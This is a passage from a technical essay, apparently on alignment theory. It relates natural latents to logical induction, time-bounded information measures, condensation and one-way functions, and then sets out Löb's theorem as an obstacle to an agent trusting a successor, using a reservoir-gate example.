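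For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the published list, say on day t, the trader's net worth could be as low as minus t/2 dollars. After that, every share is certain to be worth a dollar and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares together are worth at least 10 dollars under every plausible assignment. A market that kept offering those prices would lose without limit.

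A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. For any single trader, there are prices at which it gains nothing by trading, and their construction relies on this. They combine a growing list of traders into one composite trader and each day find prices at which the composite can gain almost nothing.

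"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, and shows that its algorithm has 12 of them. The algorithm was designed only to be computable and to resist exploitation in practice, and the other ten properties follow. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, it does not choose what to think about, and its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

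### What the traders enforce

The proofs of these properties mostly describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, prices must converge, because if the price of φ kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

In the limit, the inductor's prices also form a coherent distribution over all the ways of completing the theory. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day at a profit of 10 cents. Similar traders force the prices of refutable sentences to 0 and, when A and B are mutually exclusive, make the price of "A or B" equal the sum of their prices.

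A logical inductor's price for an undecidable sentence stays strictly between 0 and 1 dollar, even in the limit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Then the sentence "on every input, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is undecidable. The inductor will eventually confirm each instance, but its price for the general sentence will always stay below a dollar.

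An inductor can price the individual instances accurately long before it could check them. Suppose an efficient program writes out a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which are theorems, however long their proofs. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. In the example above, "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but takes a long time to verify. For large n, an inductor prices it near a dollar by day n, perhaps millions of days before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the rest.

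### Fixed sentences

Alice can use an inductor's prices as her distribution. For the prime-counting programs, she reads off four prices, one for each combination of outputs. These may not add up to a dollar on a given day, but she can rescale them so that they do. The rescaled prices form an ordinary probability distribution, so entropy, the chain rule and the translation theorem apply to it. No published work appears to have combined natural latents with logical induction this way, and the arguments below are new unless a source is named.

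Suppose Alice and Bob each run a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. In the limit, both assign probability 1 to the true parity of the prime count, so they agree. But the parity then has zero entropy, as it did for the coherent reasoner.

Before the limit, the prices still have entropy, but two logical inductors have no reason to agree. The logical induction criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. A market remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, because we could write the changed prices into the program of any trader that exploited the new market, and that trader would then exploit the original. On day 1000, Alice's inductor may price "odd" at 90 cents and Bob's at 20 cents.

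Undecidable sentences keep their entropy in the limit, but the inductors may disagree about them forever, because their limiting prices can depend on which traders were used to build them. Suppose φ is undecidable and one inductor's construction includes a trader with a very large budget that buys φ whenever it costs less than 90 cents. If the price stayed below that, this trader would accumulate a huge holding. Deduction never rules out that φ is true, and in that case the trader's winnings would exceed anything the other traders could lose to it. The construction prevents such gains, so the limiting price must be at least 90 cents. Another inductor, with an equally rich trader that sells φ whenever it costs more than 10 cents, has a limiting price of at most 10 cents.

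Disagreement of this kind does not always prevent translation, because a deterministic latent needs less than the full premise of shared probabilities. Alice's latent Λ is a function f₁ of X₁, and f₁(X₁) is also a variable in Bob's model. One can therefore carry out the whole proof using Bob's probabilities, with f₁(X₁) in place of Λ:

H(f₁(X₁) | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + H(f₁(X₁) | X₂).

The term for X₁ disappears because X₁ determines f₁(X₁). The right side contains Bob's mediation error and his uncertainty about f₁(X₁) given X₂. If both are small, his latent nearly determines Alice's concept, even if he and Alice assign quite different probabilities to its values.

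The two sentences about the consistency of Peano arithmetic pass this test. Alice may give the theory a 90% chance of being consistent and Bob 10%. But arithmetic proves the sentences equivalent, so in the limit both inductors assign probability 0 to a mismatch in their truth values. Any latent Bob uses to explain the connection must contain the shared truth value.

The test fails when the connection between sentences exists only in an agent's beliefs. Let φ and ψ be sentences for which all four combinations of truth values are consistent with arithmetic. Alice's inductor might settle on probabilities close to 1/2 that both are true and 1/2 that both are false, while Bob's settles close to 1/4 for each combination. Bob treats the sentences as nearly independent, so a constant is enough to explain them, but a constant carries no information about the common factor that Alice believes in.

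Among fixed sentences, only latents whose redundancy is a theorem are certain to translate in the limit. Someone with the proof of equivalence could match the two concepts without using probabilities.

### Sentences too hard to predict

The best case for extending natural latents to mathematics comes from long lists of sentences instead of single ones. Let Tₙ be a tower of n tens, so that T₁ = 10, T₂ = 10¹⁰, and T₃ is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. Let φₙ be the sentence "the number of primes below Tₙ is odd". An efficient program can write down these sentences, but checking them soon becomes infeasible. If the answers show no pattern that a reasoner could detect, the sensible probability for each sentence is 1/2.

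Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors arrive at such prices. A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make, even if the method uses the inductor's own prices. For such a list, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. In their example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, an inductor learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

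A rough argument shows why. Suppose the price of φₙ fell below 45 cents on infinitely many days, although half the sentences are true. A trader could buy on exactly those days. Because this is an efficient way to select sentences, half of the ones the trader buys are true, so it pays less than 45 cents for shares worth 50 cents on average. The full proof must also handle answers that arrive long after the trade.

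The theorem implies that if the list is pseudorandom for both Alice's and Bob's inductors, their prices tend to the same p, however differently the inductors were built. Both reasoners still remain uncertain about each new sentence. Wentworth and Lorell have to assume a shared distribution, but for these sentences it follows because neither reasoner can be exploited.

Suppose the two prime-counting programs take n as input and report the parity of the number of primes below Tₙ. For each n, Alice and Bob price the four combinations of outputs. If the parities are pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, then so are "both programs print odd" and "both programs print even", and their prices tend to 50 cents. A mismatch is refutable for every n, so its price tends to 0 by provability induction. This requires the programs to match on every input, but it doesn't require a general proof that they are equivalent.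 The parity is then a natural latent for both reasoners, with errors that shrink to zero, and each reasoner's concept translates into the other's.

The example also works when the connection is not a theorem. Suppose the second program uses a shortcut that gives the wrong parity on 1% of inputs, with no detectable pattern in the mistakes. The probabilities then tend to 0.495 for each of the two matching combinations and 0.005 for each of the two mismatches. Let Alice use X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and someone who knows only X₂ has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, it determines Alice's to within 0.081 bits. Neither reasoner can prove that the programs agree on a new n, but all inductors for which the list is pseudorandom reach the same probabilities, and the translation theorem applies.

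The agreement holds only in the limit, which is a severe restriction. The theorem does not bound how long two inductors can take to agree, so it does not guarantee agreement on any single question, such as the parity of the number of primes below 10⁴⁰. It applies to a reasoner with a long record of similar questions. Alice and Bob also have to index the questions in the same way, which is analogous to the requirement that they divide their observations into the same X₁ and X₂.

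We usually do not know whether a particular list is pseudorandom. Nobody appears to have proved it for the parities of prime counts, and such proofs are generally far beyond current methods. But pseudorandom lists do exist. Both inductors are computable, so a program with enough time can simulate them along with a growing set of selection methods, and choose each new answer so that half the answers each method selects are still true. The theorem therefore applies to some lists, although the ones built this way are artificial.

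The theorem also favours latents that are answers to specific questions over latents that are general frequencies. An unknown frequency p is the mathematical analogue of a die's bias, but in the limit an inductor's prices match p, so p has no entropy left. Only the answer to each new question remains uncertain, and a natural latent exists only where several computations depend on the same answer. The theory can describe a concept like "the parity that both programs compute", but a general concept like "how often these programs print odd" becomes a constant once the reasoner has learned it.

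Finally, whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on the reasoner's computing power. Informally, the sentences must appear random to every reasoner with the same running time as the inductor. Suppose the list grows more slowly than the towers of tens, and Bob has enough computing power to find each answer by day n while Alice does not. Bob's prices then go to 0 or 1 and his outputs have no entropy, while Alice's outputs still have one bit, even though both have seen the same theorems and neither has made a mistake. In Bob's model the parity for each n is a known constant, so the translation inequality holds trivially, with zero on both sides. For Alice, the same parity is the concept she wants to find in Bob's model. An agent that builds a smarter successor is in Alice's position.

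## Measures of information that count the cost of computing

Entropy doesn't depend on how long a calculation takes. So for a coherent reasoner, the parity of the number of primes below some huge number has zero entropy, and one latent can "determine" another that nobody could ever compute from it. Some other measures of information include running time. With the right one, mathematical facts might count as information without a logical inductor to supply the probabilities, and the translation theorem might guarantee a translation that someone could carry out.

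### Shortest programs instead of probabilities

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because few strings of that length have a much shorter program. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. Changing the programming language changes these numbers by at most a constant, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

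K applies to one particular string and needs no probability distribution. That removes the premise that is hardest to justify in mathematics, because Alice and Bob no longer have to share probabilities. They only have to be looking at the same two strings, X₁ and X₂. The chain rule also survives, under the name symmetry of information:

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x | y),

up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the length of the strings. The translation theorem therefore carries over. If short programs recover Λ from X₁ and from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ have little in common beyond what Λ′ contains, then a short program turns Λ′ into Λ.

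This measure still assigns almost no information to mathematical facts. Let Tₙ again be a tower of n tens, and for each n from one to a million, record whether the number of primes below Tₙ is odd or even. The resulting list is a million bits long and may look perfectly random, but a program of at most a few thousand bits can print it by counting the primes below each tower in turn. No physical computer could finish running that program, but K ignores running time. Bob's latent therefore "determines" the list to within a few thousand bits, even if the latent is blank.

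Even when no program can answer every question of some kind, the answers to a long list of them can have a short description. For example, no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether Peano arithmetic proves it. But consider the first million sentences in order of length. A program that is given the number of provable sentences among them can search through all proofs, mark each sentence on the list when it finds a proof, and stop when it has marked that many. The remaining sentences are unprovable. The number fits in 20 bits, so a short program and 20 extra bits give all million answers.

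### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a probabilistic version and a version based on program length. It measures how much of a description one has to retrieve to answer particular questions, and ignores the description's total length. Abram Demski's 2025 review of the theory explains this with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and they fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The score is the total amount of text they fetch, and lower is better.

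In the probabilistic version, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The tags are what Eisenstat calls the contribution relation, which specifies the latents that contribute to each given variable. Together, those latents must be enough to reconstruct the variable. The size of a notebook is its entropy conditional on the notebooks that have all of its tags and more, since the clerk will have fetched those too. No arrangement can score below the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

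In a small example with the three coins S, A and B, X₁ consists of S and A, and X₂ consists of S and B. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches under three arrangements.

| Arrangement of notebooks | Question X₁ | Question X₂ | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for X₁ and one for X₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A single notebook with S, A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S with both tags, A and B with one tag each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
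| Lowest possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first arrangement stores S twice, and the second burdens a guest who has one question with a coin that has nothing to do with it. Only the third is perfect, and its shared notebook contains the natural latent S. This works only if guests can ask several questions at once, because otherwise storing S twice would have no disadvantage.

Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond, and that approximately perfect ones correspond approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation. For any group of the given variables, all of Alice's latents that contribute to the whole group, including those that also contribute to other variables, form a collection. Bob has a corresponding collection, and each is a function of the other. The theorem compares collections because one latent may make sense only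 together with others, as a notebook on fluid mechanics may make sense only to someone who also has the one on differential equations.

Natural latents are a special case of condensation. One can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting the latent in a notebook with every tag and the rest of each observable in its own notebook, which at most doubles the error. In the other direction, collecting every latent that contributes to more than one observable produces a latent that satisfies mediation and weak redundancy.

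Condensation can also describe structure at several levels. Suppose two photographs show one bicycle and two show a different bicycle of the same make. The make is visible in all four, but it doesn't explain why the two photographs of each bicycle are especially alike. No single latent can both be recovered from each photograph and account for all the resemblances, so the four photographs have no natural latent in the strong sense. A condensation has one latent for the make, which contributes to all four photographs, and one for each bicycle, which contributes to the two photographs of it.

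Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation. Demski attributes this to a quantity called interaction information, which can be negative. An example is the set of three questions about the fair coins X₁ and X₂ and about D, which records whether the coins match. Each answer alone has one bit, while any two answers, or all three, have two bits. A notebook tagged with only one question would have to be empty, because the other two answers determine its answer. The second answer does add a bit to the first, and that bit must be in a notebook shared by the second and third questions. By the same reasoning, each pair of questions has its own one-bit notebook. The clerk would then fetch three bits for a guest who asks all three questions, when two should be enough, so condensation doesn't solve the problem with D.

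*research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity*, the first part of a survey of open problems in the theory, describes a looser condition called almost perfect condensation. A latent has to be recoverable from any sufficiently large share of the variables it contributes to, rather than from each one alone. This suits the bias of a die, which no single roll reveals. In the survey's example, someone draws several biased dice from a bag, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. If the latents contribute to clearly different sets of observations, Alice's and Bob's condensations should match latent for latent. Otherwise, each of Alice's latents is determined by a few of Bob's. The survey calls for less artificial examples and mentions cases that remain unclear, such as a random walk that two people divide into segments at different places.

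Condensation looks promising for mathematics because its given variables need not be observations. Demski prefers to think of them as questions of interest, which could include questions about prime counts. But he also writes that the theory "completely ignores computational cost". The clerks follow any instructions in the notebooks perfectly, and the theory doesn't count the work this takes. Suppose the guests ask only whether the number of primes below various towers of tens is odd or even. The clerks can answer every question from one notebook that contains the definition of a prime and instructions to count, and the other notebooks can stay empty. In the probabilistic version, even that notebook has zero entropy, because its contents could not have been different.

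*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches a version in which one main program consults a list of separate strings. The score for a set of observations is the total length of the strings that the program cannot do without. For a picture of two red squares, these strings would describe a red square in general and the position of each square. Running time does not affect the score here either. The method also fails for very small pieces of information. In a long sequence of independent bits, 70% of them ones, each bit has 0.88 bits of entropy, but a string that records it must be at least one bit long. Storing the 70% figure therefore does not shorten the total unless one groups the bits together.

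### Putting a limit on time

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is usually a polynomial. The prime-counting program is far too slow to meet this limit, so the shortest program that prints the million parities in time may be one that simply contains the list. Kᵗ would then be about a million bits, though proving that no shorter program works seems out of reach. The first million digits of π still have a small Kᵗ, because a short program can compute them in seconds on an ordinary computer.

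The measure still assigns almost no information to a single answer, because one of the two programs "print odd" and "print even" gives the correct parity for 10⁴⁰, and both are short and fast. As with logical inductors, the measure becomes informative only for long lists of questions.

The limit also makes information hard to measure. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse it on more than a negligible fraction of random inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do. Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial t slightly above n or larger. "Mildly" means that every efficient randomized algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of strings of length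 n, for some fixed polynomial p. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) connects this hardness to information, because efficient procedures cannot reliably recover a string's time-bounded description length from the string alone. If one-way functions exist, Alice therefore has no efficient method that always works for checking how close her latent comes to satisfying conditions stated in terms of Kᵗ.

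Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps probabilities and restricts the predictor instead. One first fixes a class V of allowed predictors, such as all programs below a certain size and running time. A predictor sees Z and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct value, so a predictor that always answers 1/2 to a yes-or-no question loses exactly one bit. The uncertainty H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, and the usable information that Z gives about Y is

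I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose someone picks n at random between 1 and a million and asks for the parity of the number of primes below Tₙ. Let V be a set of fast programs that are much too short to store a million answers. The parity's ordinary entropy given n is zero, because n determines it. But if no program in V can predict the parity better than a random guess, H_V is one bit, so the parity counts as information. The probabilities come from the random choice of question, so Alice and Bob need to agree only on how questions are chosen and what V contains.

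*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) explored a similar idea. It proposed measuring how much a good predictor of mathematical facts changes its prediction for one computation after learning the result of another. One possible application was to identify parts of different hypotheses that have the same meaning, which is close to Alice's problem with Bob. TsviBT concluded that the proposal did not work as stated and that researchers should probably sidestep this kind of problem.

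Usable information can violate the data processing inequality, the rule in ordinary information theory that nothing one does to n can increase the information it gives about Y. The limited predictors get no usable information about the parity from n, but they get a full bit from the sieve program's output on n, even though that output is a function of n. Xu and colleagues welcomed this violation. Computation can create usable information, which fits the way successive layers of a neural network extract features that make a prediction easier.

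### The order of learning begins to matter

When computing time is limited, the chain rule that the translation theorem relies on fails, because the total uncertainty about two things can depend on which one is considered first.

Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps each 256-bit string to a unique 256-bit string. Let x be a random 256-bit string, and suppose that no feasible method recovers x from f(x) with probability above 2⁻¹²⁸. Describing x and then f(x) takes about 256 bits in total, almost all of them for x, because a short, fast program computes f(x) from x.

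If f(x) is described first, it also takes about 256 bits, because it is as random as x. Suppose a fast program of k bits could then compute x from f(x). Picking a k-bit program at random and running it on f(x) would recover x with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. By assumption this probability cannot exceed 2⁻¹²⁸, so k must be at least 128. In this order, the same pair of strings takes at least about 384 bits in total.

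*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Longpré and Mocas with proving in 1993 that symmetry of information fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity if one-way functions exist. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) describes a later result by Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira for a randomized version of the measure. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry of information fails on average for pairs of strings that an efficient program can generate.

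*Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a chain rule holds for a related measure. Under this rule, for any efficient way of generating pairs x and y, and with a probability as close to 1 as any polynomial requires, the complexity of x given y is at most the complexity of the pair minus that of y, plus log t. This is guaranteed for infinitely many string lengths, though perhaps not all. If the chain rule generally worked for time-limited reasoners, secure cryptography would therefore be impossible.

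Symmetry of information may hold for nondeterministic measures even if one-way functions exist. A nondeterministic machine can guess an answer and then check it, and these measures don't count the computation needed to find the right guess. Such a machine can easily recover x from f(x) by guessing x and checking that f maps it to the right value. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* notes that it is unclear how one-way functions could rule out symmetry of information for nondeterministic measures. Such measures would help Alice only if somebody supplied the correct guesses.

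### Two identical concepts with no feasible translation

The same function f gives a case where the translation theorem holds but is useless. The example and the argument in the rest of this discussion are new, and no outside reviewer has checked them.

Let x be a random 256-bit string. The observables X₁ and X₂ each consist of x and their own private random bits. Alice's latent is x, and Bob's is f(x). Both satisfy the natural latent conditions exactly. Anyone who sees either observable can read x and compute f(x), which gives redundancy. Since f(x) determines x, the observables are independent given f(x), which gives mediation. By the theorem, each latent is then a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept by the theory's standard.

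Alice can quickly turn her concept into Bob's by computing f, but turning Bob's concept into hers requires inverting f. Even if an attack reduced the work to 2¹²⁸ steps, a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. Practical candidates for f from number theory often need strings longer than 256 bits to be this secure, but the rest of the example doesn't depend on the length.

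Bob's earlier trick of storing a coin flip in the number of prime factors of a large number had a similar effect. That latent contained extra randomness that the observables did not reveal, so requiring Bob's latent to be natural as well might have excluded it. The same requirement does not exclude the example with f, because f(x) contains no extra randomness and is perfectly natural.

### A theorem for reasoners with limited time

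One can reply that f(x) mediates only for a reasoner with unlimited time. A limited reasoner that knows f(x) cannot work out x, but if it then sees X₁, it can read x directly and predict the part of X₂ that contains x. For this reasoner, X₁ and X₂ are therefore far from independent given f(x).

Usable information quantifies this. Let V contain all feasible predictors. If a predictor given f(x) had an average loss below 128 bits on x, it would assign the true x a probability above 2⁻¹²⁸ on average, and sampling from it would invert f too often. So H_V(x | f(x)) is at least 128 bits, whereas a predictor also given X₁ has zero loss. The mediation error is zero in the ordinary sense but at least 128 bits when predictors are limited to V.

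This suggests that a translation theorem might survive if one restates every condition for limited reasoners. The usual proof is not available, because the chain rule fails, but a different one is short. Say that Λ′ mediates for limited reasoners, with error m, if the following holds for every quantity Y that one can feasibly compute from X₂. Someone who already knows Λ′ gains at most m bits of usable information about Y by seeing X₁. Suppose Alice's latent Λ is feasible to compute from X₂. By the definition of usable information,

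H_V(Λ | Λ′) = I_V(X₁ → Λ | Λ′) + H_V(Λ | X₁, Λ′).

The first term on the right is at most m, because Λ is one of the quantities covered by the condition. The second is at most H_V(Λ | X₁), because a predictor can ignore an input it doesn't need. Therefore

H_V(Λ | Λ′) ≤ m + H_V(Λ | X₁).

If Alice can also feasibly compute Λ from X₁, the last term is zero. When the left side is small, some feasible predictor, given Bob's latent, assigns high probability to the correct value of Alice's, so the translation can be carried out in practice. In the example with f, the error m is at least 128 bits, so the inequality correctly gives no guarantee.

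The weakness of this argument is that its condition already assumes most of the conclusion. In ordinary information theory, once X₁ gives no further information about X₂, the data processing inequality ensures that it gives none about anything computed from X₂. That inequality fails for usable information, so the definition of m has to cover every such quantity explicitly. Alice also can't easily check the condition. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples, so she could test the condition for her own Λ by training predictors on examples of both latents, but one of those predictors would already be a translator.

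A second version of the condition requires something that Bob's model may already provide. Suppose the model includes a feasible program that generates a version of X₁ from Λ′, and another that generates X₂ from Λ′ with fresh random numbers. Suppose also that no feasible test, even one given Λ′, can tell the generated X₁ and X₂ from the real ones with more than a small advantage δ. Finally, suppose the values of Λ that Alice computes from the real X₁ and the real X₂ disagree with probability at most ε.

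1. In the generated data, the two values of Λ must agree with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. Otherwise, comparing them would be a feasible test that told the generated data from the real data too well.

2. Alice translates Λ′ by generating a new X₁ from it and computing Λ from the result. On generated data, this value agrees with the one from X₂ with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, by the first step.

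3. Generating a new X₁ and making this comparison is also a feasible test. Its success rate on the real X₂ can therefore be lower by at most δ. Alice's translation agrees with the value she would compute from the real X₂ with probability at least 1 − ε − 2δ.

Bob's latent f(x) fails this condition, because a program that generated a convincing X₁ from f(x) would have to find x. But the condition can hold if f has a trapdoor (a secret key that makes f easy to invert) and Bob's program contains the key. Alice can then translate by running Bob's program, even if she never finds the key inside it.

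It is unclear whether anyone has published a theorem of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem puts no limit on computation, and neither does Eisenstat's. The survey of open problems in condensation does not discuss how much computation is needed.

Both versions allow mathematical facts as observables. Suppose n is random and X₁ and X₂ are the outputs of the sieve and the analytic program on input n. The parity is then a natural latent for limited reasoners and carries one full bit of information. The input n alone mediates between X₁ and X₂ for a coherent reasoner, but not for limited ones. Unlike the guarantee from logical induction, this guarantee does not depend on a limit, but it applies to questions drawn at random and not to any particular question.

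The difficulty returns when Bob has more computing power than Alice. If he can count the primes below Tₙ, he only needs to store n. His program generates both outputs by doing the count, and for him n mediates perfectly. Alice's method of translation requires her to run that program, but she doesn't have enough computing power. She can translate Bob's concepts only if he stores the results of his long calculations in a form she can read, instead of recomputing them whenever he needs them.

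## Löb's theorem and the obstacle to trusting a successor

An agent without the computing power to rerun its successor's calculations can still hope to rely on their results. If both agents act on proofs, relying on a result means inferring φ from □φ. Löb's theorem restricts when a theory can justify that inference about its own proofs.

### The theorem and its proof

Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list, and let □φ mean that φ is provable in T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T therefore proves an instance □φ → φ of its soundness schema only when it also proves φ, which makes the instance trivial, because any statement implies a theorem.

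*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If T proved the plausible claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable in T, then T would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

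- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding one line gives a proof of χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, but now as a theorem of T.

For any φ, the proof also needs a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Roughly, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such a ψ exists because Gödel's coding lets a formula describe a calculation whose output is the formula's own code.

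Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third condition.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
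9. ψ, from line 8 by the other half of the equivalence.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by the first condition.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for every φ. The assumption enters only at line 7, where it turns "φ is provable" into φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1.

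Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T remains consistent when we add "not φ" as an axiom. If T proved □φ → φ, the enlarged theory would prove that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T does not prove □φ → φ.

### Two sluice gates

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents a model, which Yudkowsky developed with Marcello Herreshoff, of an agent with a goal G and a theory T. The agent takes an action, such as building a successor, only if T proves that the action either achieves G or changes nothing important. To keep the formulas short, G here includes the outcome in which nothing important changes.

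The following example is new, but it uses their rule. A parent agent controls a reservoir, and G is "the village below the dam stays dry tonight". The parent wants to build a faster successor that can open the north gate or the south gate. Let N and S be the sentences "the successor opens the north gate" and "the successor opens the south gate". The successor uses the same theory T and the same rule. By reading its code, the parent can prove:

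- if the successor opens neither gate, then G;
- N → □(N → G);
- S → □(S → G).

The parent has already proved N → G from the fact that the north gate drains into an old quarry. The south channel runs past the village, and the parent needs a month to work out whether it would hold the water, so it wants a faster successor.

To approve the successor, the parent still needs S → G. It could get there from S → □(S → G) if it also had

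□(S → G) → (S → G).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T proves S → G, and the eleven lines above would convert any short proof of this into a fairly short proof of S → G. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent must therefore either do the month of work itself or build a successor that can open only the north gate.

If T does not prove S → G, the successor will never open the south gate, but the parent cannot use T to show that no proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "T does not prove S → G" implies that T is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency either.

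The two agents use the same theory and the same sentence for "the village stays dry", so their concepts already match and need no translation, but the obstacle remains.

Adding the missing principle as an axiom would be dangerous. Suppose T includes □G → G, and the successor opens the south gate exactly when it finds a proof in T of S → G. T can then prove S → G without any facts about water. If the successor opens the gate, it has found a proof of S → G. T can verify that search, so T also proves S, and therefore proves G. By the new axiom, G is true. This argument is a proof of S → G that the successor can find, so it opens the gate whether or not the channel holds. The argument repeats the proof of Löb's theorem. For this successor, S is equivalent to □(S → G), so S → G is equivalent to □(S → G) → G, which is ψ with G in place of φ.

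### Trusting only weaker theories

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, including its instances for formulas about an arbitrary number n. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T. In the reservoir example, the parent proves □(S → G) → (S → G) in one line, because □ means provability in T.

The successor then has the original problem and can approve only agents that use a theory weaker than T. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+1000 can approve a chain of a thousand successors before reaching T. Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (December 2013) compares this supply of trust to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as a cell divides.

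An agent could start with a theory T+ω that includes the soundness schemas for all of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. It could then approve a successor that uses T+n for any n, but it would have to choose a particular n. If it picks a trillion, the countdown starts there. Larger infinite ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past ω, don't help because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

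Each step down also loses mathematical ability. Soares's walkthrough illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that regrows extra copies of part of itself after each cut. Every hydra eventually dies, whatever the player does. For each particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that hydras of that height die, but proving this for all heights at once takes a stronger theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus its soundness schema. The walkthrough attributes the extra strength to knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but consistency alone is not enough, because the proof has to get from "for every height h, Peano arithmetic proves that hydras of height h die" to "for every height h, hydras of height h die".

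### Attempts to loosen the rule

If T cannot infer φ from □φ, perhaps the agent could simply act on either one. The walkthrough examines several versions of this idea.

One version defines a licence L(x) for each action x. L(x) holds if x is safe or if T proves L(x):

L(x) ↔ Safe(x) ∨ □L(x).

□L(x) → L(x) follows immediately from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves L(x) for every action x, safe or not. The rule therefore licenses even flooding the village, although it seems to require every chain of licences to end in a proof of safety.

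Another version accepts an action x if T proves that x is safe, or proves that T proves it, and so on to any finite depth. The parent then learns that its successor has proved "there is some depth k at which x is safe". To use this, the parent must conclude that such a depth really exists, which again requires assuming that T is sound.

A third attempt replaces the descending sequence of theories with an endless one. T₀ has the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ has it for T₂, and so on, so no theory has the schema for itself. But all the theories follow the same pattern, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. For any φ that does not mention the indices, T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, and so φ holds. By Löb's theorem, T₀ proves every such φ, including 0 = 1.

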